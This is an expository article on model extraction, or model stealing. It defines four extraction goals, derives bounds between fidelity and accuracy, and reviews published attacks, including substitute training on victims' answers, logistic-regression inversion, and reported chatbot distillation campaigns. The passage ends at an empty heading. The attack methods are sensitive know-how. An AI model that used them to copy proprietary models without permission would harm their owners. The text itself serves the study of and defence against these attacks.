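# The four objectives of model stealing: exact, functionally equivalent, fidelity and task-accuracy extraction

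## What a model-stealing attacker wants and what it can see

Model extraction, or model stealing, is an attack in which someone builds a copy of a machine-learning model that its owner keeps private. Typically, the owner runs the model as an online service that returns predictions for customers' inputs, while the model itself stays on the owner's computers. The attacker is a customer who gathers enough predictions to work out the model's numerical parameters or train a substitute. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting sensitive data in machine learning, uses "extraction" only for attacks through the prediction interface and classifies breaking into the server to download the model file as direct theft.

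Owners want to keep their models secret partly because models are expensive. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues point out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) that searching for a good design often costs more than the final training run. (The paper appeared at USENIX Security in 2020, and later work often follows its way of sorting attacks.) Collecting the training data costs money too. Owners also want secrecy for security and privacy, because a spam filter loses much of its use once spammers know its rules, and a model can carry traces of its training records.

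### The model under attack

Research on extraction has dealt mostly with classifiers. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) collects 97 papers on stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of which attack image classifiers. A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed number of classes, such as "cat", "dog" or "horse". A computer stores an image as a list of $d$ numbers, and the classifier is a function that turns them into $K$ numbers, one per class.

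In a neural network, that function is a chain of layers. A layer takes a list of numbers $a$, multiplies it by a matrix $A$, adds a list $B$, and passes each result through a fixed nonlinear function. The usual choice is the ReLU, $\max(0, x)$, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the rest alone:

$$a \mapsto \mathrm{ReLU}(Aa + B).$$

Without the ReLU, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single linear step. The entries of $A$ are the weights and those of $B$ are the biases. The weights and biases of all the layers together are the model's parameters, written $\theta$. The architecture is the number of layers, the width of each layer, and the nonlinear function that follows it.

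Even a toy network has many parameters. A network that classifies 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits using a single hidden layer of 16 ReLU units has 784 × 16 weights and 16 biases in its first layer. Its second layer has 16 × 10 weights and 10 biases, for a total of 12,730 parameters. One of the image classifiers that Jagielski and colleagues attacked has 193 million.

The last layer has no ReLU. It produces $K$ raw scores, the logits, and a formula named softmax converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

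$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The class with the highest probability is the label, here "cat".

The parameters start as random numbers and are adjusted during training. A procedure called gradient descent compares the network's probabilities with the correct labels on many examples and repeatedly shifts each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error.

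### What the service gives away

The standard assumption about the attacker is query access: it can choose inputs and see the model's answers, and nothing else. (The power a chip draws while it computes, or the messages that some encrypted services exchange with their clients, can reveal a good deal more.) How much query access is worth depends on what an answer contains. Jagielski and colleagues list five grades, which look like this for the image above:

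| Grade of answer | What the attacker receives |
|---|---|
| Label only | cat |
| Label and score | cat, 67% |
| Top-k scores (here k = 2) | cat 67%, dog 24% |
| All scores | cat 67%, dog 24%, horse 9% |
| Logits | 2, 1, 0 |

A label shows which side of a decision boundary the input is on, but not how far it is from the boundary. Probability scores also show the distance, so a tiny change to the input produces a tiny, measurable change in the output. Logits contain slightly more information than the full set of probabilities, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

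Attackers also differ in how many queries they can make and in what they know beforehand. Queries may be limited because the service charges for each one or might detect suspicious use. Some attackers have images like those in the victim's training set, and some know the model's architecture. Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks on image classifiers into 24 sets of starting conditions, based on the attacker's data, its knowledge of the architecture, and how detailed the model's outputs are. An attack that works under one set of conditions may be useless under another.

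### Theft and reconnaissance

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two reasons for wanting a copy. The first is theft, where the attacker wants a model that performs the task without paying for its development or for each prediction. A thief has no use for the victim's mistakes and would prefer a copy that avoided them.

Recent disputes over chatbots fit this motive. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own products. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, extended the accusation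 to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a warning they issued together. These accounts come from the injured party and its government, but they describe laboratories copying skills such as coding and step-by-step reasoning rather than seeking the model's parameters. The defence likewise focuses on limiting how much training material gets out. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

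The second motive is reconnaissance, in which the attacker uses the copy to prepare another attack on the victim. One such attack uses adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. They are much easier to construct for a model whose parameters the attacker holds, because the attacker can calculate which pixels to alter and in which direction. An example that fools one model often fools a similar one, so the attacker does the work on the copy and sends the victim only the finished image. This avoids the risk of detectable queries that *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes.

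Another is membership inference, which means finding out whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the training data. Models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on, so the attacker looks for unusually high confidence. A copy is useful for this only if it closely reproduces the victim's confidence. For reconnaissance in general, correcting the victim's errors makes a copy less useful, because the attacker needs it to behave as the victim does.

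### Attacks before the goals had names

Both motives are older than the terms. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied a spammer who has label-only access to a filter: the spammer can send messages to a test account and see which ones are blocked. The filter is a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each feature of the message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The attack starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and changes the first into the second one feature at a time until the filter's decision changes. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. For continuous features, the attacker can then vary each one to find where the decision changes, and so measure every weight relative to the weight of that first feature. The attacker can recover only relative values, because multiplying all the weights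 and the threshold by the same positive number changes no decision.

Lowd and Meek had no interest in a complete copy, though. Their spammer wants one message that gets through with as few changes as possible. In their experiments, on filters that they trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, the features were words that are either present or absent, and in that setting they proved that even finding the sign of every weight is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in all cases. The attack got by without the signs. Against one type of filter, with a list of 1,000 common words to choose from, the median disguise took 12 word changes and about 10,000 queries. (That leaves out the runs that never found a first informative word, 27.6% of all runs against this type.)

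Eleven years later, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, turned to commercial prediction services, most of which returned scores along with labels. The simplest of their attacks shows what a score is worth. Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no questions, computes $w \cdot x + \beta$ from the input $x$ and squeezes the result into a probability $p$ with the function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The attacker knows $\sigma$ and can undo it:

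$$w \cdot x + \beta = \sigma^{-1}(p).$$

Each answer is therefore a linear equation in the $d$ weights and the one bias, so an attacker who queries $d+1$ suitably independent inputs can solve for every parameter. On the data sets that Tramèr and colleagues tried, this took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, for less than ten cents at Google's prices of the time. Extraction is still possible without the scores, but it is slower. Their label-only attacks on several kinds of model matched the target on more than 99% of the input space, with up to 100 times as many queries.

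They also attacked live services. Copying a digit classifier on Amazon's platform took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying a decision tree on BigML's took 4,013 queries. Both copies agreed with the original on every input tested. The researchers had trained the victim models themselves, in their own accounts, and the models were small. Their success showed that the interfaces leaked, but it is little evidence of how a large neural network would fare.

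Tramèr and colleagues gave three reasons for extracting a model: to avoid query charges, to get at private training data, and to evade a detector. The first is theft and the other two are reconnaissance. Their best example of reconnaissance involves a face-recognition model for 40 people. An earlier attack could reconstruct a recognisable face from the model's answers, but it needed about 20,600 queries per face, or some 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues instead used 41,216 queries to extract a copy, then reconstructed all 40 faces on their own machine. The copy was only approximate, but the faces looked the same as those from the true model.

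### What "stolen" left open

By this point researchers were using one word for rather different achievements. The vocabulary was already inconsistent. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of the field, lists "copy attack", "duplication attack" and "mimicking attack" among the names for model stealing, and "mentor model" and "secret model" among those for the victim. The measurements caused more confusion. Tramèr and colleagues use "extraction accuracy" for the share of inputs on which copy and victim agree, but most people would take an accurate copy to be one that gets the answers right. Tramèr and colleagues note in a footnote that the two can differ, since a copy may predict the true labels better than the victim does and still match the victim poorly.

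Jagielski and Papernot (2020), in *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'*, illustrate the difference between fidelity and task accuracy with three lines that separate crosses from dots. The victim's line misclassifies four points. A second line, at a slightly different angle, misclassifies the same four, and a third classifies every point correctly. A thief would prefer the third line because it is the most accurate, while a reconnaissance attacker would prefer the second because it reproduces the victim's mistakes. A report that "the model was stolen" therefore doesn't help until it specifies which kind of copy the attacker has.

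The confusion caused practical problems. Jagielski and colleagues wanted to compare their method with an earlier attack that read a network's weights from a chip's power consumption, but they could not compare agreement with the victim because the earlier paper reported only the copy's accuracy. Their table of past attacks lists Lowd and Meek under complete recovery of the classifier's behaviour, which fits Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features but not their spam experiment. Attacks are still hard to compare even though the goals have been separated. In the 47 papers on image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues found no measure of success that all of them report, and at most 11 of the papers share the same starting position.

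Jagielski and colleagues distinguish four goals of model stealing. Exact extraction recovers the victim's architecture and every parameter value, which they regard as a strawman goal for an attacker who sees only inputs and outputs. Functionally equivalent extraction produces a model whose output equals the victim's on every possible input, though its parameters may differ. Fidelity extraction produces a model that agrees with the victim as often as possible on a chosen distribution of inputs. Task-accuracy extraction produces a model that predicts the true label at least as often as the victim does.

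## The four objectives defined, and what each guarantees

Jagielski and colleagues use one notation for all four goals. The victim is a function $O$ that takes an input $x$ from $\mathcal{X}$, the set of all possible inputs, and returns a list of class probabilities. The attacker's copy is $\hat{O}$, and $\arg\max O(x)$ is the victim's label for $x$.

Exact extraction means $\hat{O}_\theta = O_\theta$. The copy has the victim's architecture and the same value for every parameter. Even exact extraction does not require recovering the training data or training settings, because they are not part of $O$.

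Functionally equivalent extraction drops the requirement on parameters and keeps the one on outputs:

$$\hat{O}(x) = O(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}.$$

For an image classifier, "every input" includes pictures of pure static that no customer would send. Equivalence also depends on what counts as the output. Lowd and Meek's attack recovers a spam filter's weights only up to a common positive factor, which is enough for equivalence if the filter returns just "blocked" or "not blocked", but not if it also returns its score.

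Fidelity extraction involves two choices. One is a distribution $\mathcal{D}_F$ over inputs, and the other is a similarity function $S$, which is a test that a pair of outputs passes or fails. The goal is to maximise

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_F}\big[S(\hat{O}(x), O(x))\big].$$

Jagielski and colleagues use label agreement for $S$, so two outputs count as similar if both models assign the same class. The right distribution depends on what the attacker wants the copy for. Membership inference needs agreement on natural data, including outliers, while building adversarial examples needs agreement on slightly altered images. Agreement can vary a good deal between distributions. In one of their experiments, copies agreed with the victim on 93% of ordinary test images, 67% of adversarial ones and 60% of random noise.

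Task-accuracy extraction uses a distribution $\mathcal{D}_A$ over pairs of an input $x$ and its true label $y$. The goal is to maximise

$$\Pr_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}_A}\big[\arg\max \hat{O}(x) = y\big].$$

The victim $O$ does not appear in this formula. It matters only as a source of training labels and as the standard to match or beat. A model trained without querying the victim could also meet that standard.

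### Which goals imply which

Exact extraction gives functional equivalence, because two models with the same architecture and parameters return the same output on every input, at least if they run on the same arithmetic.

Functional equivalence in turn gives a fidelity of 1 on every distribution $\mathcal{D}_F$ and for every similarity function $S$ that counts identical outputs as similar, as any sensible one does. Since $\hat{O}(x) = O(x)$ for every $x$, the two outputs are similar on every input, regardless of how often $\mathcal{D}_F$ produces it.

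If the copy has a fidelity of 1 under label agreement on the task's inputs, the two models name the same class with probability 1, so their accuracies are equal. That is enough to "match" the victim, but if the victim makes mistakes, the copy's accuracy is not the maximum that the formula for task accuracy requires.

None of these steps works in reverse. Take a network and swap two units in a hidden layer, moving their weights along with them. Every output stays the same, but the list of parameters is different, so the new network is functionally equivalent to the old one without being an exact copy. (Changes of this kind are why query access cannot deliver exact extraction.)

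Perfect fidelity can fall short of functional equivalence in two ways. First, the copy may differ from the victim on inputs that the fidelity measure doesn't cover. If the top-left pixel is black, stored as zero, in every image of a handwritten digit, the weights on that pixel never affect the answer, so a copy with quite different weights there could agree with the victim on every digit. A query with a white corner could reveal the difference. Second, label agreement ignores scores. If the victim returns 67%, 24% and 9% for cat, dog and horse, and the copy returns 40%, 35% and 25%, they agree on the label. That copy would be of little use for membership inference even if its fidelity were 1.

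Finally, equal accuracy does not imply perfect fidelity, because two models can make the same number of mistakes on different inputs.

The goals also differ in how well anyone can check them. A random sample of inputs gives an estimate of fidelity or accuracy, but no finite sample can confirm functional equivalence, which is a claim about every input. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, even with all the weights of both. In practice, as Oliynyk and colleagues point out, researchers use the fidelity metric to measure both equivalence and fidelity. A perfect score on a test set is therefore evidence for equivalence but not proof of it, and any further support has to come from how the attack recovered the weights.

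### How far accuracy and fidelity can diverge

Let $a$ be the victim's accuracy, $b$ the copy's accuracy, and $F$ the share of inputs on which the two models give the same label, all measured on the same inputs. Each input has one true label.

When both models are right, they agree. The victim is wrong on a share $1-a$ of the inputs and the copy on a share $1-b$. Even if these mistakes never overlap, both models are right on the remaining share $a + b - 1$, so $F$ is at least that large.

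When exactly one model is right, they disagree. If the victim is more accurate than the copy, it must be right on at least $a - b$ of the inputs where the copy is wrong, and the same argument applies with the roles exchanged. So they disagree on at least $|a-b|$. Together:

$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; F \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|.$$

The inequalities also apply outside model stealing. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) proves the lower bound for a company that retrains its own model and finds that some predictions have changed. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares the mistakes of people and vision models, gives both bounds for a slightly different quantity, the share of cases in which two observers are both right or both wrong. This is the same as label agreement when there are only two classes, but with more classes, two models can both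 be wrong and still predict different classes.

If the victim is right 90% of the time and the copy is always right, both bounds on fidelity equal 90%, so the fidelity is exactly 90%. If both models are right 90% of the time, the bounds are 80% and 100%. Out of 100 images, the victim might get the first ten wrong and the copy the next ten, and they would agree on 80. Or they might get the same ten wrong, with the same wrong labels, and agree on all 100.

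Accuracy and fidelity conflict on inputs that the victim gets wrong, because the copy can give either the true label or the victim's label, but not both. Once the copy is more accurate than the victim, the upper bound becomes $F \le 1 + a - b$, so each additional percentage point of accuracy lowers the maximum fidelity by one point. For example, a copy with 95% accuracy can agree with a victim with 90% accuracy on at most 95% of inputs.

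When the copy is less accurate than the victim, the upper bound on its fidelity is $1 - a + b$. This bound rises with the copy's accuracy $b$, and in practice accuracy and fidelity usually improve together. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a classifier with 95.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. As they raised the number of queries from 250 to 4,000, the copy's accuracy rose from 87.98% to 93.29% and its fidelity from 88.79% to 93.99%. An attacker at this stage has little reason to choose between the two goals, since better training improves both.

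### What a fidelity score leaves open

A fidelity of 94% sounds like strong evidence that the copy has learned the victim's habits, including the bad ones. Most of it comes from inputs that both models get right, though. Write $e$ for the share of inputs on which the copy repeats the victim's mistake, and $c$ for the share on which it corrects the mistake. Fidelity counts the inputs on which both are right, plus $e$. The copy's accuracy counts the inputs on which both are right, plus $c$. Subtracting one from the other gives

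$$F - b = e - c.$$

In the CIFAR-10 attack with 4,000 queries, the difference is 0.70 percentage points, and the victim is wrong on 4.25% of the images. The copy repeated 0.70 points' worth of those mistakes if it corrected none of them, and about 2.5 points' worth if it either corrected or repeated every one. So it reproduced between 16% and 58% of the victim's errors, which is a wide range for reconnaissance, and the published figures don't allow a narrower estimate.

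Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, address this by reporting a third number, joint accuracy, the share of inputs on which victim and copy both give the true label. Fidelity minus joint accuracy is exactly $e$. They trained 180 copies of each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers and found that the copies reproduced the victim's right answers far better than its wrong ones. As a result, strong attackers reached higher fidelity against more accurate victims. The bounds do not require this pattern in how copies learn, since an inaccurate victim can in principle have a copy with 100% fidelity.

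A high fidelity score may also be due less to the theft than it seems. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 five times with different random starting points. Each model was about 91.7% accurate, and any two agreed on about 92% of the images, although none was trained on another's outputs. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed on less than 85%. An attacker with the victim's training data could presumably get similar fidelity without sending any queries.

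One way to allow for this is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of inputs on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is what that share would be if they made mistakes independently. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that for two equally accurate classifiers, $\kappa$ is the probability that one copies the other's result instead of producing its own independently. It also shows that $\kappa$ is zero whenever exactly one of the two is perfect. The flawless copy of a 90% victim therefore has a fidelity of 90% and a kappa of 0, which seems right, since it repeats none of the victim's mistakes. For the five retrained models, the figures above imply a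 kappa of at least 0.48, as if they had copied about half of each other's results, although no copying took place. This is because kappa removes the agreement that comes from accuracy alone, but not the agreement that comes from shared training data and a shared architecture.

Fidelity also doesn't determine how much two copies of the same victim differ. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* describes fidelity as accuracy measured against the victim's predictions instead of the true labels, so the same lower bound applies. Two copies that each agree with the victim on 95% of inputs may disagree with each other on up to 10%.

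Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, looked for such differences. They took one stolen model per task and made thousands of variants by switching off a few of its units at random. In one task, predicting from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, they could find a variant that contradicted the stolen model on 8 to 10% of the people, even when they switched off so few units that fidelity stayed high. They also report that between 20% and 74% of the people received a different prediction from at least one variant. That figure is less informative because it can only grow with more variants, and there were 5,000 at each setting. The variants are also altered versions of a single copy, not the results of separate attacks. Still, the experiment supports the modest conclusion that a fidelity score measures how often a copy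 departs from the victim but doesn't show whose predictions change, a serious limitation if the model decides on loans.

The table sums up the position for each goal.

| Goal | What success guarantees | What it leaves open | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | The victim's architecture and every parameter, and so its output on every input | The training data and training settings | Tampering with an encrypted protocol, or exploiting hardware leakage |
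| Functionally equivalent | The victim's output on every input, and so its accuracy on any task | Which of the many equivalent parameter settings the victim has | Calculating the weights from carefully chosen queries |
| Fidelity | Agreement at a measured rate on one distribution | Other distributions, the scores (if $S$ compares labels), and which inputs the copy gets differently | Training a copy on the victim's answers |
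| Task accuracy | True labels at a measured rate on the task | Whether the copy resembles the victim where the victim is wrong | Training a copy on the victim's answers |

### How later papers redraw the scheme

Later papers often cite these definitions and then change them. *SNIFF* (2020), on recovering networks by causing faults in the hardware, keeps all four goals and ranks exact extraction as the strongest. (It also prints "minimizes" in the definition of fidelity, which would reward a copy for disagreeing with the victim.)

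In *SEEK*, an attack on encrypted prediction services, Chen and Fan (2022) also keep the four objectives but define functional equivalence more strictly. The copy must have the same structure as the victim and the same parameters up to a symmetry, meaning a change to the parameters that leaves every output unchanged. This describes well what an attacker gets by calculating the weights one layer at a time, and it lets researchers compare the two models parameter by parameter. But some copies with the same outputs as the victim don't meet this definition. Jagielski and colleagues mention that adding a dead unit, which never contributes to the output, doesn't change a network's behaviour. A copy that lacks the victim's dead units therefore returns the same output on every input and meets the original definition, but it fails Chen and Fan's because its structure is different. Their definition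 is better for stating what the attacker has learned about the victim's parameters, while the original is better for stating what the copy does.

*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) lists three types of model extraction. It leaves out exact extraction and calls functional equivalence the most exact method. The omission matters little for attacks through queries, because those attackers can observe only the model's behaviour, and the three remaining goals all concern behaviour. But it leaves no name for an attack that recovers the actual parameters. If "most exact" means functionally equivalent, a reader cannot tell whether an attacker with access to the hardware has also obtained the parameters.

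*BarkBeetle* (2025), which steals decision trees by causing faults, also uses three types. It counts a copy as functionally equivalent if it behaves "identically, or nearly identically" on any input. Attacks that work with rounded numbers need some tolerance, and other papers state how much they allow. Without a stated tolerance, "nearly" removes the guarantee that distinguishes functional equivalence from high fidelity.

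Several papers reduce the objectives to two categories. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, divide attacks into task accuracy and fidelity and treat functional equivalence as a way of making fidelity precise, although Carlini and Jagielski had helped to write the longer list. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) links accuracy to theft and fidelity to reconnaissance, and treats equivalence as a special case of fidelity. *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) calls equivalence the limit of fidelity extraction, a phrase that goes back to Jagielski and colleagues' introduction.

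The two-way split is easy to remember and matches the two motives for stealing a model. Equivalence is a limit of fidelity in the range of inputs covered as well as in the score. A copy is equivalent if its fidelity is 1 on every distribution, with an $S$ that accepts only identical outputs. (For any input $x$, one of these distributions always returns $x$, and a fidelity of 1 there means $\hat{O}(x) = O(x)$.) A fidelity of 1 on a single distribution is not enough, as the digit with the black corner shows. An attacker who trains a copy on natural photographs and reaches 99.9% fidelity on more natural photographs may have made no progress on the rest of $\mathcal{X}$.

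*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* instead classifies attacks by what the attacker steals, either exact properties of the model or its approximate behaviour. The exact properties are the learned parameters, the architecture, and the training hyperparameters (settings such as the strength of the penalty on large weights). An attacker who steals behaviour aims either to match the victim's level of effectiveness, which corresponds to task accuracy, or to predict consistently with it, which corresponds to fidelity.

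This scheme covers attacks that the other lists miss. An attacker may want only the architecture, to train it for another task. An attacker who already has the whole model may still want the hyperparameters, which exact extraction, as Jagielski and colleagues define it, would not supply. The survey also splits consistency into fidelity, measured on real data, and transferability, measured on adversarial examples. Transferability is the share of examples built to fool the copy that also fool the victim. It is a looser test than label agreement. If the copy labels an altered picture of a cat "dog" and the victim labels it "horse", the example has transferred even though the labels disagree.

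Functional equivalence has no natural place in this arrangement. A copy whose parameters match the victim's only up to a symmetry behaves identically but does not have the exact values. The survey files such attacks under learned parameters and correctly notes that stealing the parameters also yields identical behaviour. However, a copy can behave identically without having the same parameters, and the heading obscures this difference. The survey also assigns behaviour attacks to a goal by the metric each paper reports, so a paper that reports both accuracy and fidelity counts under both goals. This is practical for sorting a hundred papers, but the metric researchers report may not reflect their attacker's goal.

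*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists a different set of four goals: replicating functionality, recovering exact parameters, inferring the architecture, and reconstructing training data. Reconstructing training data falls outside Jagielski and colleagues' scheme because it produces a set of records rather than a model. "Replicating functionality" means building a substitute with similar outputs, which could describe functional equivalence, fidelity or, loosely, task accuracy. If the victim is 90% accurate, a substitute that makes no mistakes and one that repeats all of the victim's mistakes would both count.

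## Task-accuracy extraction: training a model on the victim's answers

An attacker who only wants a model that does the job can use the victim as a source of training data. The attack takes three steps:

1. Collect inputs of the kind the task involves. They need no labels, so photographs from the web may do.
2. Send them to the victim and record its answers.
3. Train a new model, the substitute, to give the same answers.

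The last step is ordinary training. Gradient descent adjusts the substitute's parameters to reduce the cross-entropy, which measures how far the substitute's probabilities $f(x)$ are from a target $y$:

$$H(y, f(x)) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log f(x)_k.$$

Normally $y$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class, but here it is whatever the victim returned. The attacker doesn't need to know how the victim works, so the same method works on any kind of classifier.

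### What probabilities add to a label

If the victim returns only "cat" for an image, the sum has a single term, and the substitute learns to raise its probability for cat. If the victim returns 67% cat, 24% dog and 9% horse, the substitute also learns that this cat looks more like a dog than a horse. Over many images, the substitute learns from these probabilities which classes resemble each other. It would need more examples to learn this from labels alone.

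Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. As Oliynyk and colleagues point out, a company that distils its own model can usually look inside the larger model and reuse the original training data. A thief is limited to distillation methods that need only the trained model's outputs.

Distillers often soften the victim's probabilities $p$ with a setting called the temperature, $T$:

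$$y_k = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Jagielski and colleagues settled on $T = 1.5$ after a random search. At this value, the cat's 67%, 24% and 9% become about 57%, 29% and 15%, so the less likely classes count for more.

Researchers disagree about how much the probabilities help in practice. Oliynyk and colleagues cite several papers in which training on probabilities produced better copies than training on labels. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, found almost no benefit. They gave the attacker part of the victim's own training inputs and trained substitutes on three kinds of target: the victim's full probabilities, its labels alone, and the true labels. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and on MNLI, a language task about whether one sentence follows from another. All three substitutes reached nearly the same accuracy, and none learned faster than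 the others. The probabilities helped only when the attacker had few suitable inputs and added very different ones to enlarge the set.

This is likely because a well-trained classifier is almost certain about its training examples, so its probabilities for them add little information to the label. It is less certain about unfamiliar inputs, so its probabilities for those give another model more to learn from.

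### Copying a model trained on a billion photographs

Jagielski and colleagues tried the method on a victim classifier trained on 1 billion Instagram images. They measured accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The victim's first choice was right for 84.2% of the test images, and the right class was among its top five for 97.2%.

The attacker had none of the Instagram images. It had either 10% (about 130,000) or all 1.3 million of ImageNet's public training photographs, without their labels, and sent each one to the victim. For comparison, the researchers trained the same two architectures, ResNet-v2-50 and the larger ResNet-v2-200, on the same photographs with ImageNet's own labels. The table gives top-five accuracy in per cent.

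| Substitute | Share of ImageNet | ImageNet's labels | Victim's probabilities | Victim's top five scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2-50 | 10% | 81.86 | 82.71 | 82.97 |
| ResNet-v2-200 | 10% | 83.50 | 84.81 | 85.00 |
| ResNet-v2-50 | 100% | 92.45 | 93.00 | 93.12 |
| ResNet-v2-200 | 100% | 93.70 | 94.26 | 94.21 |

Training on the victim's probabilities gave higher accuracy than training on the public labels in every comparison, by 0.55 to 1.31 percentage points. (The paper's text gives the gains with 10% of the data as 1.0 and 1.9 points, perhaps because it refers to first-choice accuracy.) Jagielski and colleagues considered these gains significant because the best ImageNet results were improving by about one point a year. Hiding all but the top five scores did nothing to stop the attack.

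Still, no copy came near the victim's 97.2% accuracy. The researchers counted the attack as a success if the copy beat the model trained on public labels, a lower bar than matching the victim. Going from 10% to 100% of the photographs raised accuracy by nine or ten points, far more than switching from public labels to the victim's answers did. The experiment also had no run with only the victim's labels, so it cannot show whether the small gain came from the probabilities or from the victim's better labels for ambiguous pictures.

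### Fewer queries through unlabelled data

An attacker can often collect far more images than its query budget lets it send to the victim. Semi-supervised learning lets it train on the rest as well. One method rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and adds a rotation loss, which trains the network to predict the angle as well as the class. The angle is known without any labelling, and to predict it the network has to learn what objects normally look like. With 10% of ImageNet labelled, top-1 accuracy was 61.2% with public labels alone, 62.5% with the rotation loss added, and 64.5% with the rotation loss and the victim's answers.

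MixMatch, a stronger technique, trains the network on its own predicted labels for the images that the attacker did not query. Jagielski and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs whose classes are the ten digits. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Data set and method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, queried images only | 79.25 | 89.47 | 94.25 | 97.36 |
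| SVHN, MixMatch | 95.82 | 96.87 | 97.07 | 97.36 |
| CIFAR-10, queried images only | 53.35 | 73.47 | 86.51 | 95.75 |
| CIFAR-10, MixMatch | 87.98 | 90.63 | 93.29 | 95.75 |

On both data sets, MixMatch with 250 queries did better than plain training with 4,000. With 4,000 queries on SVHN, MixMatch brought the copy within 0.29 points of the victim's accuracy.

These copies are impressive, but the attacker already had every image in the victim's training set, 73,257 for SVHN and 50,000 for CIFAR-10, and lacked only the labels. It got 250 answers from the victim, about 25 per class. A person could label 250 house numbers in an afternoon, and a substitute trained on those labels would probably have done about as well.

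### Separating the theft from the attacker's own data

Shafran and colleagues make this objection to the field as a whole. They argue that stealing a model for its accuracy makes sense only if it costs less than building one honestly, which requires collecting data, labelling it and training. At Amazon's price of 4 cents an image, labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost $2,400. One known attack needs no real images but sends 20 million synthetic ones, so it saves money only if a query costs less than $0.00012. An attack with 3,000 real images breaks even at 80 cents a query, but the attacker has to find suitable images.

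In Shafran and colleagues' experiments, suitable images mattered more than anything else. Against a CIFAR-10 victim with 95.54% accuracy, an attacker with a tenth of the victim's training images reached 79.21%, and one with half of them reached 92.09%. Adding images from other data sets helped attackers who had almost no training images, but it added at most 1.4% for an attacker with half the training set. Because true labels worked as well as the victim's, Shafran and colleagues conclude that the victim was serving as a labelling service, and that other sources of labels are sometimes cheaper. They allow for exceptions such as medical data, where labels are expensive.

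That comparison suggests a general way to measure how much an attacker gained from a particular victim. A second substitute is trained on the same inputs, from the same starting weights, but with labels from another source. Its accuracy doesn't depend on the victim, so the gain is the difference in accuracy between the two substitutes. For the ImageNet attack, this was the 0.55 to 1.31 points given above. If the attacker has no other source of labels, it is fairer to compare the first substitute with a model trained on what the attacker already had, so that the gain includes the benefit of every label the victim supplied.

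Many substitutes don't start from random weights. An attacker can download a network trained on ImageNet, which already recognises a good deal in a photograph, and continue training from there. Of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, 29 do not mention whether the substitute was pre-trained, so a reader cannot tell how much of the substitute's accuracy came from pre-training.

Other omissions make the results hard to compare. A copy's accuracy means little without the victim's, and papers often report the largest number of queries they allowed instead of the number the attack needed. Some attacks also use the victim to label a validation set for deciding when to stop training, and Oliynyk and colleagues recommend counting those queries too. Attacks with real images mostly use fewer than 50,000 queries, while those with synthetic images often use millions, so two attacks can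 reach the same accuracy without being equally efficient. The evidence is also narrow because 45 of the 47 papers attack classifiers of CIFAR-10 or of the small grey images in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

### How the copy can differ from the victim

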